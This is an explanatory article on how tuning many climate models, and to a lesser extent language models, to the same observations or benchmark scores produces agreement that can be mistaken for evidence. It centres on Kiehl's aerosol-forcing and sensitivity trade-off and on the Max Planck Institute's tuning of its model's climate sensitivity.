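# Spurious consensus from tuning many models to the same observational or benchmark targets

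## What is tuning, and why does agreement among tuned models need explaining?

Tuning, or calibration, means adjusting a model after seeing its results so that it matches a known target. Climate scientists tune computer models of the Earth to observations such as the planet's average temperature. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, tune theirs to scores on standard tests. When many teams tune to the same target, their models tend to agree on it, even if they differ on other results. Spurious consensus is the mistake of taking that agreement for agreement about how things work, or about results that nobody tuned the models to match.

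### What a climate model computes

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and calculates, step by step, how air, water and heat move between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, the boxes of the atmosphere are typically about 100 kilometres across and lie in about 50 layers, and each step covers 10 to 30 minutes. The laws of fluid motion and of the conservation of mass and energy govern what passes from box to box. Most clouds are far smaller than a box, so the model cannot simulate them individually. Its builders instead use a formula, called a parameterisation, to estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from quantities that the model calculates, such as the box's average humidity and temperature.

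These formulas contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement determines, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall. Real crystals fall at many speeds, but the formula uses one average for the whole box, and no instrument measures that average. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, varied this number in four climate models. When it increases, the ice falls out sooner and the ice clouds shrink, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers adjust the number to bring both flows close to the observed value of about 240 watts per square metre.

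On balance, clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and that figure is uncertain by several watts. Changing the global energy balance by one watt per square metre typically moves a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people had caused 1.37 °C of warming by 2025. A modeller who left the cloud settings at their first guesses could easily get a planet too hot or too cold by more than that, so some tuning is unavoidable.

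### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other agents cause. A positive forcing warms the planet. The standard estimates come from Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a 2021 chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. They estimate that greenhouse gases caused a forcing of 3.84 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019, with a very likely range of 3.46 to 4.22.

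Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, mostly have the opposite effect. They reflect sunlight and make clouds reflect more of it. The chapter's estimate of this aerosol forcing over the same period is −1.1 watts per square metre, with a range of −1.7 to −0.4. Aerosols may therefore have offset close to half of the greenhouse forcing or only about a tenth of it.

A feedback is a further change in the energy balance that warming causes. Cloud feedback is the part due to clouds. For example, if low clouds over the subtropical oceans thin out as the water warms, more sunlight gets in and the warming grows. The IPCC estimate for all clouds together is an extra 0.42 watts per square metre for every degree of warming, with a range from slightly below zero to 0.94. Cloud feedback contributes more to the overall uncertainty than any other feedback.

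Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming, in degrees, after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A doubling imposes a forcing of about 3.9 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it sheds that much extra heat, so that approximately

sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ ÷ extra heat lost per degree of warming.

If the planet loses an extra 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, doubling CO₂ warms it by 3 °C, which is the IPCC's best estimate. If a stronger cloud feedback reduces that loss by 0.3 watts, to 1.0, the warming rises to 3.9 °C. The IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5 °C.

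The warming so far depends on both forcing and sensitivity, so a model can reproduce the observed warming with weak forcing and high sensitivity or with strong forcing and low sensitivity. Jeffrey Kiehl found this trade-off among the models he compared in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007).

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes three stages of training for a model with about 375 billion weights. In pre-training, the model processes 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and the training program adjusts the weights to better predict each next token.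 Mid-training continues this process on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as searching the web or using software tools, a program scores the results, and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

Around this automatic process, people make many decisions about data, methods and versions, largely based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of school mathematics problems with their answers. The K2 Team runs such tests throughout development and uses the results to shape later stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, went further and assembled a suite of benchmarks specifically to choose between options while building their models. The work is rarely straightforward. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the team restarted a training run after a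 trillion tokens and spent a long time balancing mathematics, code and skill in several languages.

### The forms that tuning takes

In both fields people tune by setting parameters, by choosing inputs, and by keeping some versions of a model while discarding others.

Most climate scientists use "tuning" to mean setting parameters, such as the fall speed of ice crystals. In a language model, training sets the weights, and the developers set the quantities that govern training. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For one stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained versions at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating the results, averaging some of the versions and choosing one.

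Modellers have considerable freedom in choosing a model's inputs. A simulation of the twentieth century needs an aerosol forcing, and since nobody knows its exact size, a modeller can pick from a wide range. For a language model, the main input is the training text. The K2 Team compared three mixtures, one heavy in web pages, one in mathematics and one in examples of instructions and answers. They trained 33 small models on each mixture and used the results to forecast how full-sized models would score on 13 benchmarks. In actual runs with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture came out ahead, with an average of 40.5 against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. The forecast for 31 billion weights reversed the order, with 57.4 for web-heavy and 55.1 for instruction-heavy, and the team followed the forecast.

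The same team searched its training data for copied benchmark questions and removed tens of thousands of documents that contained them. This stops a model from memorising answers, but the 13 benchmarks were still tuning targets because their scores determined the choice of training data. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) automates this kind of choice. Its method samples many possible data mixtures, builds a low-compute stand-in model for each, ranks the stand-ins on a suite of benchmarks, and trains a predictor on those rankings to search for better mixtures.

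Discarding versions is the least visible way to tune, because the rejected ones usually aren't recorded. Hourdin and colleagues note that climate modellers arrive at a working model partly by selecting combinations of components that give acceptable results. Language-model developers save checkpoints, or copies of the weights at various moments, and often average several into a new candidate. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the checkpoint that the developers selected and eight of the averaged alternatives are within 0.3 percentage points of one another in both English and German accuracy. The selected checkpoint scores highest of these nine in English and lowest in German, so the choice of target determines which candidate is kept.

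Hourdin and colleagues prefer to keep "tuning" for the setting of parameters, though they allow that choosing a model's resolution and complexity is tuning "in a wide sense". The wide sense is the useful one for explaining agreement. If someone builds twenty models, compares them all with the temperature record and publishes only the three that fit, those three will agree even though nobody adjusted a parameter.

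### Ten clocks at noon

Suppose someone sets ten clocks to the same radio time signal at noon. A visitor who looks at them a moment later finds that they all agree, but only because they were set to the same signal. The visitor can't tell from this whether the clocks keep time, because a clock with a dead battery would also agree if someone had set its hands to twelve.

The reading at noon is the tuning target, the observation or benchmark score that someone used to adjust or select the models. The reading at six the next morning is an off-target quantity, which is anything people use a model to predict or do but did not tune it to match. The springs or circuits that drive the hands are the mechanism. Models can agree on almost any combination of these three and differ on the rest. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock may show the same time all night although they work quite differently. Two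 clocks of the same make may also agree all night while both run slow.

Compensation occurs when two or more faults, or two or more differences between models, offset each other on the target but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, a pendulum clock that loses a minute in the warm afternoon and gains one in the cold night is right every noon but wrong at sunset. Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning a climate model to a few measures can cause compensation, improving those measures while producing unphysical behaviour in others.

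For a climate model, the target may be the warming of the past century, the mechanism includes the aerosol forcing and the cloud feedback, and the warming of the next century is off-target. For a language model, the target is a set of benchmark scores, the mechanism is whatever computation produces the answers, and nearly everything users will ask is off-target. Ettinger and colleagues held back a few benchmarks and did not run their base models on them until release. Their 32-billion-weight model averages 61.9 on three mathematics benchmarks that guided the development of Olmo 3, and Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, averages 62.0. On a held-back mathematics benchmark, they score 29.6 and 40.3 respectively. This is only one pair, picked for its near-tie, so it cannot show how often such gaps occur, and Meta's developers worked to their own targets.

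A quantity is a target only for the models that were tuned to it. Modelling groups differ in whether they tune to a given temperature record, so the same record may be a target for one team and an independent check for another. Hourdin and colleagues therefore regard it as essential, when comparing models on some measure, to know which models were tuned to it.

That knowledge makes agreement weaker evidence that the models are right. If ten teams work separately without looking at the answer and all get it right, the most likely explanation is that their models have captured something true. But if all ten kept working until they got it right, they would have agreed whether or not their models had captured anything true. Knutti, a climate scientist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants models to "do the right thing for the right reason", because scientists intend to use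 them outside the range in which they have been tested.

### Why scientists read climate models as a group

Most comparisons of climate models rely on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has coordinated common experiments since 1995. According to *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), it has grown from one experiment with 21 models to hundreds of experiments with more than 100 models. Its numbered phases correspond to generations of models. CMIP3 dates from the mid-2000s, CMIP5 and CMIP6 followed, and CMIP7 is under way. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30 modelling centres are expected to take part in CMIP7.

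In one of the experiments, the historical simulation, every centre tries to reproduce the climate since 1850 from a shared record of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences. Every modeller knows the observed climate beforehand. Other experiments are artificial and measure how a model responds to a change. One of these suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide, and there are no observations to compare its results with.

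Scientists read the results together because they have no good reason to treat any single model as the right one. Each centre simplifies clouds and other small-scale processes in its own way, so a comparison can show, as CMIP explains, which results are consistent across models and which are not. Trusting a result because the models agree on it assumes that they produced it independently, but centres borrow code from one another and tune their models to shared observations.

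Agreement among the CMIP6 climate models is uneven. The IPCC expressed very high confidence that they reproduce the observed trend in global temperature, with errors small enough for scientists to identify the human contribution. But their climate sensitivities spread more widely than the IPCC's own range of 2 to 5 °C, although some of the most sensitive models also fit recent warming less well.

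## How did climate models with different sensitivities reproduce the same warming?

Two climate models that warm by very different amounts when carbon dioxide doubles should also simulate different amounts of warming over the past century, unless some other difference between them compensates. In 2007, two graphs in that year's IPCC assessment led three atmospheric scientists to suspect that such a compensating difference existed.

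Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe (2007) pointed out in *Quantifying climate change* that two graphs are hard to reconcile. The first shows 58 simulations from 14 models closely following the observed temperature of the past century. The second shows the IPCC's estimate of the total forcing that people had imposed since pre-industrial times, between 0.6 and 2.4 watts per square metre. The forcing was uncertain by a factor of four, yet the simulated warming ranged only from about 0.5 to 1.0 °C, a factor of two.

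Warming rises with forcing, so a fourfold uncertainty in forcing should produce a roughly fourfold spread in warming even if every group runs the same model. These groups ran different models, which should have widened the spread further. Schwartz and colleagues suggested two explanations for the narrower spread. The groups may have used only part of the plausible range of forcings, or those with sensitive models may have used weak forcings while those with insensitive models used strong ones.

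The fourfold range describes scientists' uncertainty about the real planet, but *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity* (Huybers, 2010) reports it as a spread among the models. To choose between the two explanations, researchers had to compare each model's own forcing with its sensitivity.

### Kiehl's comparison

Jeffrey Kiehl published such a comparison later in 2007, in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*. It covered eleven models used to simulate the twentieth century, according to *Uncertainty in climate sensitivity* (Schwartz, 2008). Nine were coupled models, which simulate the atmosphere and the ocean together, and two were energy balance models, which reduce the planet to a few equations for the heat it gains and loses.

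Kiehl compared each model's total human-made forcing with its equilibrium climate sensitivity. Total forcing varied by a factor of two across the models and was inversely related to sensitivity, so the models that warm most for a given forcing tended to have the least forcing. This was the second explanation that Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe had offered.

Kiehl then found that most of the differences in total forcing came from aerosol forcing, which varied by a factor of three across the simulations. A threefold range in aerosol forcing can produce a twofold range in the total because greenhouse forcing is large and similar in all the models. For example, if greenhouse gases contribute 2.6 watts per square metre, aerosol forcings of −0.5 and −1.5 leave totals of 2.1 and 1.1.

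Sensitivity varied widely among the models of the period, from 2.1 to 4.4 °C in the 18 that Schwartz lists as current in 2007 (a different set from Kiehl's). Most of that variation came from cloud feedback, which the groups determined only indirectly, through the formulas they chose for how clouds form and dissipate.

The inverse relation between forcing and sensitivity was loose. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, puts the correlation at about −0.5, both for Kiehl's models and for the later CMIP3 models. A perfect trade-off would give −1. At −0.5, differences in forcing statistically explain only about a quarter of the variation in sensitivity, so the compensation was partial. Kiehl's eleven models are also a small sample, although Knutti thought the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance.

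### A worked example with two models

Simple arithmetic is enough to show how the trade-off works. Suppose that people impose a forcing F and the planet warms by T degrees. The warmer planet sheds more heat to space, an extra λ watts per square metre for each degree. The ocean also takes up heat, roughly κ watts per square metre for each degree. Together these two flows balance the forcing:

F = λT + κT, so T = F ÷ (λ + κ).

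The first coefficient, λ, is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the sensitivity. Scientists at the time estimated that forcing at 3.7 watts per square metre, and the current estimate is 3.9. A value of 1.0 for the second coefficient, κ, agrees with the figures in Knutti, where the ocean takes up 0.7 watts per square metre after 0.7 °C of warming.

A model with a sensitivity of 2 °C and one with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, the ends of the range the IPCC considered likely in 2007, would both have to reproduce 0.7 °C of past warming. The less sensitive model loses 3.7 ÷ 2 = 1.85 watts per square metre to space for each degree, so it needs a forcing of 0.7 × 2.85, or about 2.0 watts per square metre. The more sensitive model loses only 0.82 for each degree, so it needs 0.7 × 1.82, or about 1.3. If long-lived greenhouse gases supply 2.6 in both models, aerosols have to offset about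 0.6 in the less sensitive model and 1.3 in the more sensitive one.

| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity (°C) | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Heat lost to space per degree, λ (W/m²) | 1.85 | 0.82 |
| Total forcing needed for 0.7 °C (W/m²) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Past warming (°C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
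| Warming under a future forcing of 6 W/m² (°C) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The two models look the same on a graph of past temperature, but if they exchanged aerosol forcings, the less sensitive one would warm by about 0.45 °C and the more sensitive one by 1.1 °C.

One model is 2.25 times as sensitive as the other, but the less sensitive model needs only about 1.6 times as much forcing to produce the same warming, because both models lose the same amount of heat to the ocean for each degree of warming. Differences in ocean heat uptake could, in principle, also partly compensate for differences in sensitivity, but Knutti found no correlation between sensitivity and ocean heat uptake efficiency in the CMIP3 models.

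The value of κ is uncertain. *Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?* (Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues, 2010) estimated that the planet was absorbing 0.37 watts per square metre after 0.8 °C of warming, which would make κ about 0.5. With that value, the two models still reproduce the same past warming if their aerosol forcings are about −1.0 and −1.7. Under a forcing of 6 they warm by 2.6 and 4.5 °C, a wider gap than with the earlier value of κ.

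That gap opens because differences in aerosol forcing no longer mask the differences in sensitivity. A total forcing of 6 watts per square metre is within the range of 4 to 9 that scientists projected for 2100 at the time, depending on emissions. Greenhouse gases accumulate over decades and centuries, whereas aerosols fall or wash out of the air in about a week, so their forcing depends on current emissions. As greenhouse gases build up, a difference of 0.7 watts per square metre in aerosol forcing becomes a small part of the total, and the difference in sensitivity becomes visible. The compensation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity hid this difference but did not cause it, and Knutti's simulations indicate that removing the compensation would hardly widen the range of long-term projections.

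Giving both models the same future forcing is a simplification, since groups also disagreed about future aerosols. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists the models' forcing in 2100 under one emissions scenario. The forcing from changes in sunlight, which is the part aerosols mainly affect, ranges from about −1.7 to +0.4 watts per square metre, partly because the groups treated aerosols differently.

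Warming in the two models would also differ if the air became cleaner while greenhouse gas levels stayed constant. With no human-made aerosols and a greenhouse forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre, the less sensitive model would reach 0.9 °C of warming and the more sensitive one 1.4 °C. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) makes the same point about the real planet. Cutting aerosols by half would raise the net forcing by a quarter if aerosols supply −1 watt per square metre and the net forcing is 2, but would double it if aerosols supply −2 and the net forcing is 1.

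### Why aerosols were the free quantity

Modellers had little room for choice with greenhouse gases, because these gases mix through the whole atmosphere, instruments measure them accurately, and ice cores preserve a record of their past concentrations. Aerosols, by contrast, vary by region and from day to day. Their particles also differ in size, shape and composition, which all affect how much sunlight they scatter or absorb.

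Satellites gave limited help in estimating aerosol forcing. As Schwartz and colleagues explained in 2010, satellite data could not clearly separate the particles that people had added from natural ones such as dust and sea salt. The instruments also had trouble detecting the smallest particles, which influence clouds. A simulation of the twentieth century also needs the aerosol forcing for years such as 1920 and 1950, before there were any satellites. In 2007 the IPCC's best estimate of aerosol forcing was −1.2 watts per square metre, with a range from −0.6 to −2.4. Both aerosol forcings in the worked example fall within that range, so both modellers could have used their values without contradicting the evidence.

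Modelling groups also had to decide which effects of aerosols to include. Besides scattering sunlight directly, aerosols have indirect effects through clouds. Water vapour condenses on the particles, so more particles divide a cloud's water into more and smaller droplets, which makes the cloud brighter. Smaller droplets are also slower to merge into raindrops, so the cloud may last longer. Of the 23 CMIP3 models that Knutti examined, only seven included the brightening and five the longer lifetime.

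Leaving out aerosols' effects on clouds can more than halve the estimated aerosol forcing. *Dangerous human-made interference with climate*, which describes simulations with a NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies model, puts the direct aerosol forcing between 1880 and 2003 at −0.60 watts per square metre and the total, including the effects on clouds, at −1.37. These are close to the values that the two models in the worked example need. A group could have moved from one column of the table to the other by adding or omitting the clouds' response to aerosols.

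Sensitivity is hard to choose because it depends on many interacting processes, and a group usually learns its model's value only near the end of development. By then it is easier to select a different aerosol dataset, or to leave out an uncertain effect, than to rework how the model represents clouds. Knutti considered it plausible that groups had made such choices with the observed warming in mind. Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues (2012) wrote of "advertent or inadvertent selectivity" in *Reply to "Comments on 'Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?'"*, which leaves open whether anyone made these choices deliberately.

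Models could also have reproduced the same warming without modelers choosing the forcing. A model's formulas for cloud and rain affect both its sensitivity and how aerosols change its clouds. Knutti suggested that changing those formulas might therefore strengthen the aerosol cooling and raise the sensitivity together, leaving the simulated twentieth-century warming about the same. Selecting the forcing would produce a similar pattern, so Kiehl's correlation can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

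Aerosols are still the largest source of uncertainty in the historical forcing. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, includes a check intended to catch models that match past warming through compensating errors. Modellers run their model with changing aerosol emissions and everything else held at pre-industrial levels. To pass, the model has to cool, and its aerosol forcing in 2015 has to lie between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre. This range would exclude a model with an extreme forcing, but both models in the worked example would pass.

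### The charge of false certainty

Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe's main objection was that the IPCC's graph gave readers "a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved". The band of simulated temperatures was narrow and lay close to the observations, and readers would naturally take the band's width as a measure of how well scientists understood the warming.

They proposed that each group run its model over the full range of plausible forcings. With forcings from 0.6 to 2.4 watts per square metre, the less sensitive of the two models above gives past warming of 0.2 to 0.8 °C, and the more sensitive one gives 0.3 to 1.3 °C. The highest of these values is more than six times the lowest, whereas the IPCC's graph showed a factor of two. The observed warming of 0.7 °C lies inside both ranges, so the record would not rule out either model.

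They also wanted all the groups to use one common forcing, which would test the models themselves. At 1.6 watts per square metre, the IPCC's best estimate for the human contribution, the two models warm by about 0.6 and 0.9 °C, revealing the difference that aerosols had hidden. This test exposes disagreement between models, but it can't show which of them is right unless the common forcing is also the true one. They acknowledged that this would require measuring the real forcing much more precisely, which is far harder.

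Knutti accepted that the compensation existed but disputed that it was misleading. Modellers know the observed warming while they develop their models, so Knutti saw the match more as a constraint on the models than as a successful prediction. A specialist can reasonably read the graph that way, but Knutti also observed that people often cite the match in support of the models. A reader who doesn't know how the groups arrived at their forcings has no basis for seeing the match as a constraint instead.

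The temperature record alone cannot determine the real climate's sensitivity. In 2010 Schwartz and colleagues calculated that, with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C for sensitivity, the long-lived greenhouse gases already in the air should eventually produce 2.1 °C of warming. Observed warming was about 0.8 °C. The delay caused by the ocean explained less than a quarter of the shortfall, and natural cooling could explain only about 15 per cent. The rest had to come from aerosol cooling, a sensitivity below 3 °C, or both, and they could not determine how much each contributed.

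They inferred a sensitivity of 2.2 °C from the best estimate of total forcing. When they allowed for the uncertainty in aerosols, the possible values extended beyond both ends of the IPCC's likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C. Kiehl's models fell at different points within this uncertainty. Each combined a forcing and a sensitivity that were together consistent with the observed warming, and the observations gave no reason to prefer one combination to another.

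### Why attribution to people does not depend on the match

The criticism by Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe concerned how much the planet warms for a given forcing. Neither that criticism nor Kiehl's finding casts doubt on the human cause of the warming. The three critics expected greenhouse gases to become the dominant forcing of the climate, which they said made an accurate value for sensitivity urgent.

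In 2007 the IPCC judged it more than 90 per cent likely that human influence had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. This conclusion rests mainly on patterns of warming and cooling in space and time. The compensation would weaken it if it rested on the match between simulated and observed global temperature. Scientists use models to simulate separately how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Each cause produces its own pattern across the globe, at different heights in the atmosphere and from decade to decade. Scientists then scale each pattern up or down until the combination best fits the observations.

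The IPCC explained that, because of this scaling, an error in the size of a forcing or in a model's sensitivity should not affect whether scientists detect a cause, as long as the pattern is right. Suppose a model responds twice as strongly to greenhouse gases as the real planet does, everywhere and in every decade. The fitting procedure multiplies the model's greenhouse pattern by one half and gets the same fit as it would with a correct model. Compensation between forcing and sensitivity affects the size of the response, which the procedure adjusts to fit the observations.

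The patterns also help to rule out natural causes. Warming from a brighter sun would look much like greenhouse warming at the surface, but the two differ over time and with height. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Knutti noted that natural forcings fail to reproduce the observed patterns even when scientists inflate the response to them. Attribution can succeed even after researchers subtract the global average trend, which is the quantity the models had matched.

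Separating greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling is harder, and Kiehl's trade-off applies here too. In some models, greenhouse gases cause warming in roughly the same places that aerosols cause cooling. The IPCC conceded that, in such cases, the past century could be explained by strong greenhouse warming with strong aerosol cooling, or by weak greenhouse warming with almost no aerosol cooling. Timing helps distinguish the two influences, because greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions rose and fell on different schedules. The contrast between the hemispheres also helps, because most industrial aerosols are in the north. Different models gave quite similar estimates of the greenhouse contribution even though their aerosol responses differed. People caused the warming under either explanation, so any remaining ambiguity is about how much greenhouse gases warmed the planet and how much aerosols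 cooled it.

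## Did modellers tune their models to the warming record?

Several kinds of decision could have produced the trade-off that Kiehl found. A team might change its model's settings until the simulated warming matches the observed warming. It might also stop changing a setting once the match looks good, leave out an uncertain process, or abandon a version that warms too much. Most climate scientists would call only the first of these tuning, but they all bring the simulated warming closer to the record. Modellers' own accounts indicate that some teams deliberately tried to match the record, others let it influence their models indirectly, and others tried to prevent it from influencing their models at all.

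### What the modelling centres reported

In August and September 2014, Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 centres that develop coupled atmosphere-ocean models, and each centre gave one set of answers. Eight centres (35 per cent) rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target. Seven (30 per cent) would not consider it at all during development, and the other eight fell in between.

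Other targets caused less disagreement. Seventy per cent of the centres said the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was decisive, and 22 of the 23 centres adjusted parameters to achieve this or some other desired property.

Only 21 per cent used simulations of the twentieth century when adjusting parameters, a smaller share than rated the warming highly. Some centres may therefore have aimed at the warming without simulating the whole century. Short runs of the atmosphere alone are enough to estimate a model's forcing and sensitivity. A modeller who knows how earlier versions behaved can use those two numbers to judge roughly how much the full model will warm.

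The centres that answered were describing their own conduct, and they may not be typical, since they were attending a workshop on tuning. Hourdin and colleagues also doubted that a centre could be certain it had never tuned to the record. A climate model contains components that people chose over many years, and nobody remembers the reasons for every choice.

*Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) covers fewer groups than the survey but in more detail, and only three of its six centres had taken part in the survey. None of the six tuned directly to the temperature trend or set its model's sensitivity to a chosen value, but several used the trend in some other way or restricted the aerosol forcing, which helps determine the trend.

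| Centre | Use of the observed warming | Restriction on aerosol forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | The simulated present had to be warmer than the simulated 1850 | Effect on clouds adjusted if stronger than −1.5 |
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) | Forcing and sensitivity chosen jointly, by comparison with an earlier model that had warmed by a reasonable amount | None separately |
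| National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) | A reasonable trend was a condition of success, but not a tuning target | Total no stronger than about −1.5 |
| NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies | None | Effect on clouds set to −1 in the simpler simulations |
| NASA Global Modeling and Assimilation Office | None | None |
| National Centers for Environmental Prediction | None | None |

The last two centres in the table build models mainly for forecasts of days to seasons, so the century's warming matters less to them.

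NCAR's limit on aerosol forcing shows how the warming record can influence a model that nobody tunes to it. In their *Response to reviewers* (2017), Schmidt and colleagues explained that the limit rested partly on the IPCC's assessment of aerosols and partly on a judgement that the real planet is unlikely to be so sensitive that only a very large aerosol forcing could explain the observed warming. NCAR therefore excluded some aerosol forcings partly because of the warming record, before it simulated the century.

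Sherwood, a climate scientist who reviewed the paper, thought the adjustment of aerosol effects was probably its most important information. The IPCC had used the aerosol forcing in climate models to help estimate the real forcing. Several centres had adjusted their models' forcing towards values they considered reasonable, but readers could easily assume that the models supplied independent evidence.

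### How the Max Planck team lowered its model's sensitivity

The fullest account of deliberate tuning comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the team changed its model over a series of experiments.

The institute's CMIP5 model had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and already simulated more warming than had been observed. After completing the simulations, the team found programming errors that affected how the atmosphere conserved energy and how the model treated partly cloudy grid boxes. The team finished a corrected version in late October 2013 and soon found that its sensitivity had doubled to about 7 °C. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds dissipated quickly as the planet warmed, and the extra sunlight warmed it further.

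The team did not want to put the errors back. It could have offset the extra warming with stronger aerosol cooling, but it had no plans to include more aerosol effects, and an adjustable aerosol scheme became available only later. It therefore decided to lower the model's sensitivity, aiming for 3 °C. When this proved difficult, the team discussed rejecting any version above 4 °C, and it would probably have rejected one below 2 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say the target reflected the team's collective experience in 2014. Nobody had worked out in detail which sensitivity the temperature record required.

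Tuning sensitivity requires a quick way to measure it. The standard method quadruples carbon dioxide in the full model and simulates 150 years, but the ocean first has to settle into a steady state, which can take months of computing. The team instead ran only the atmosphere, once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with the whole sea surface 4 °C warmer. Ten simulated years of each were more than enough, and both runs could finish overnight. Comparing them shows how much extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. The team then scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

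new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 °C × (old extra heat loss per degree ÷ new extra heat loss per degree).

The corrected version lost about half as much extra heat per degree of warming as the old one, and the team based its 7 °C estimate on this difference. This shortcut ignores changes in sea ice and the stronger warming near the poles, but it was accurate enough to guide the team's work. For one later version, it gave nearly 5 °C, while the standard method gave 4.8 °C.

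The most effective control was a parameter for shallow convection, the rising of warm, moist air that forms small clouds over the tropical oceans. The parameter sets how strongly plumes of rising air mix with the air around them. With weak mixing, the plumes rise high, rain efficiently and leave the surrounding air dry, so nearly all the model's low cloud lies in the lowest kilometre. When the planet warms, convection carries more moisture out of that layer, and much of the cloud disappears. With strong mixing, the plumes leave more moisture between about one and three kilometres up, and clouds form there too. Warming then removes cloud from the lower layer but adds some to the upper one, so the total changes less.

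Increasing this mixing could remove most of the rise in sensitivity, and an early test increased the mixing tenfold. Other changes during development then pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 °C. The team identified the settings responsible, but the next version had Arctic sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. The adjustments that had previously fixed those faults tended to raise the sensitivity. The team solved this by making clouds form more readily beneath an inversion, a layer of warmer air on top of cooler air. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C.

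Mauritsen and Roeckner checked the result by comparing the temperature record with 100 historical simulations from one version of the model and ten from its successor. The average of each set closely followed the observed long-term warming. The tuning therefore achieved its aim, but the match doesn't show that the individual cloud processes are right. The team had tuned only their combined effect, so one cloud feedback could be too strong and another too weak.

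### Would stronger aerosol cooling have worked as well?

Mauritsen and Roeckner also tested the option that their team had not taken, keeping the sensitivity at 7 °C and offsetting it with aerosols. They used a simple model with two layers, one for the surface and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. If T and T<sub>d</sub> are the warming of the two layers, F is the forcing, and C and C<sub>d</sub> are the amounts of heat needed to warm each layer by one degree, then

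C × dT/dt = F − λT + aT² − εγ(T − T<sub>d</sub>)

C<sub>d</sub> × dT<sub>d</sub>/dt = γ(T − T<sub>d</sub>).

The first equation gives the rate at which the upper layer warms. As in the earlier formula, F heats the planet and λT is the extra heat lost to space. The term aT² makes this loss grow more slowly as the planet gets hotter. The last term is the cooling from heat passing into the deep ocean, and its factor ε accounts for how the geographical pattern of warming changes the heat lost to space. Mauritsen and Roeckner chose the values so that the two layers reproduced the behaviour of the full Max Planck model.

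Reducing λ from 1.65 to 0.85 raises the sensitivity to about 7 °C. Without the aT² term, it would be only 4.8 °C, which is the forcing they used for doubled carbon dioxide (4.1 watts per square metre) divided by 0.85.

With an aerosol forcing of −0.65 watts per square metre, the sensitive version warmed about 0.5 °C more than observed. Strengthening the aerosol forcing to about −1.5 brought the total warming close to the observed value, as expected from Kiehl's trade-off. But the simulated planet was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol forcing grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. The strong aerosols therefore kept the temperature too low in the middle of the period, and the high sensitivity made it catch up with observations later.

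This problem did not appear in the previous section's worked example because the two models had to match only one number, the total warming. Matching the temperature decade by decade is harder.

The rate at which the planet is accumulating heat does not distinguish the two versions of the model, because both fit the observations. In 2011 the original version gained heat at 0.76 watts per square metre, and the version with high sensitivity and strong aerosols at 0.80. Observations for 2005 to 2015 gave 0.71 ± 0.10.

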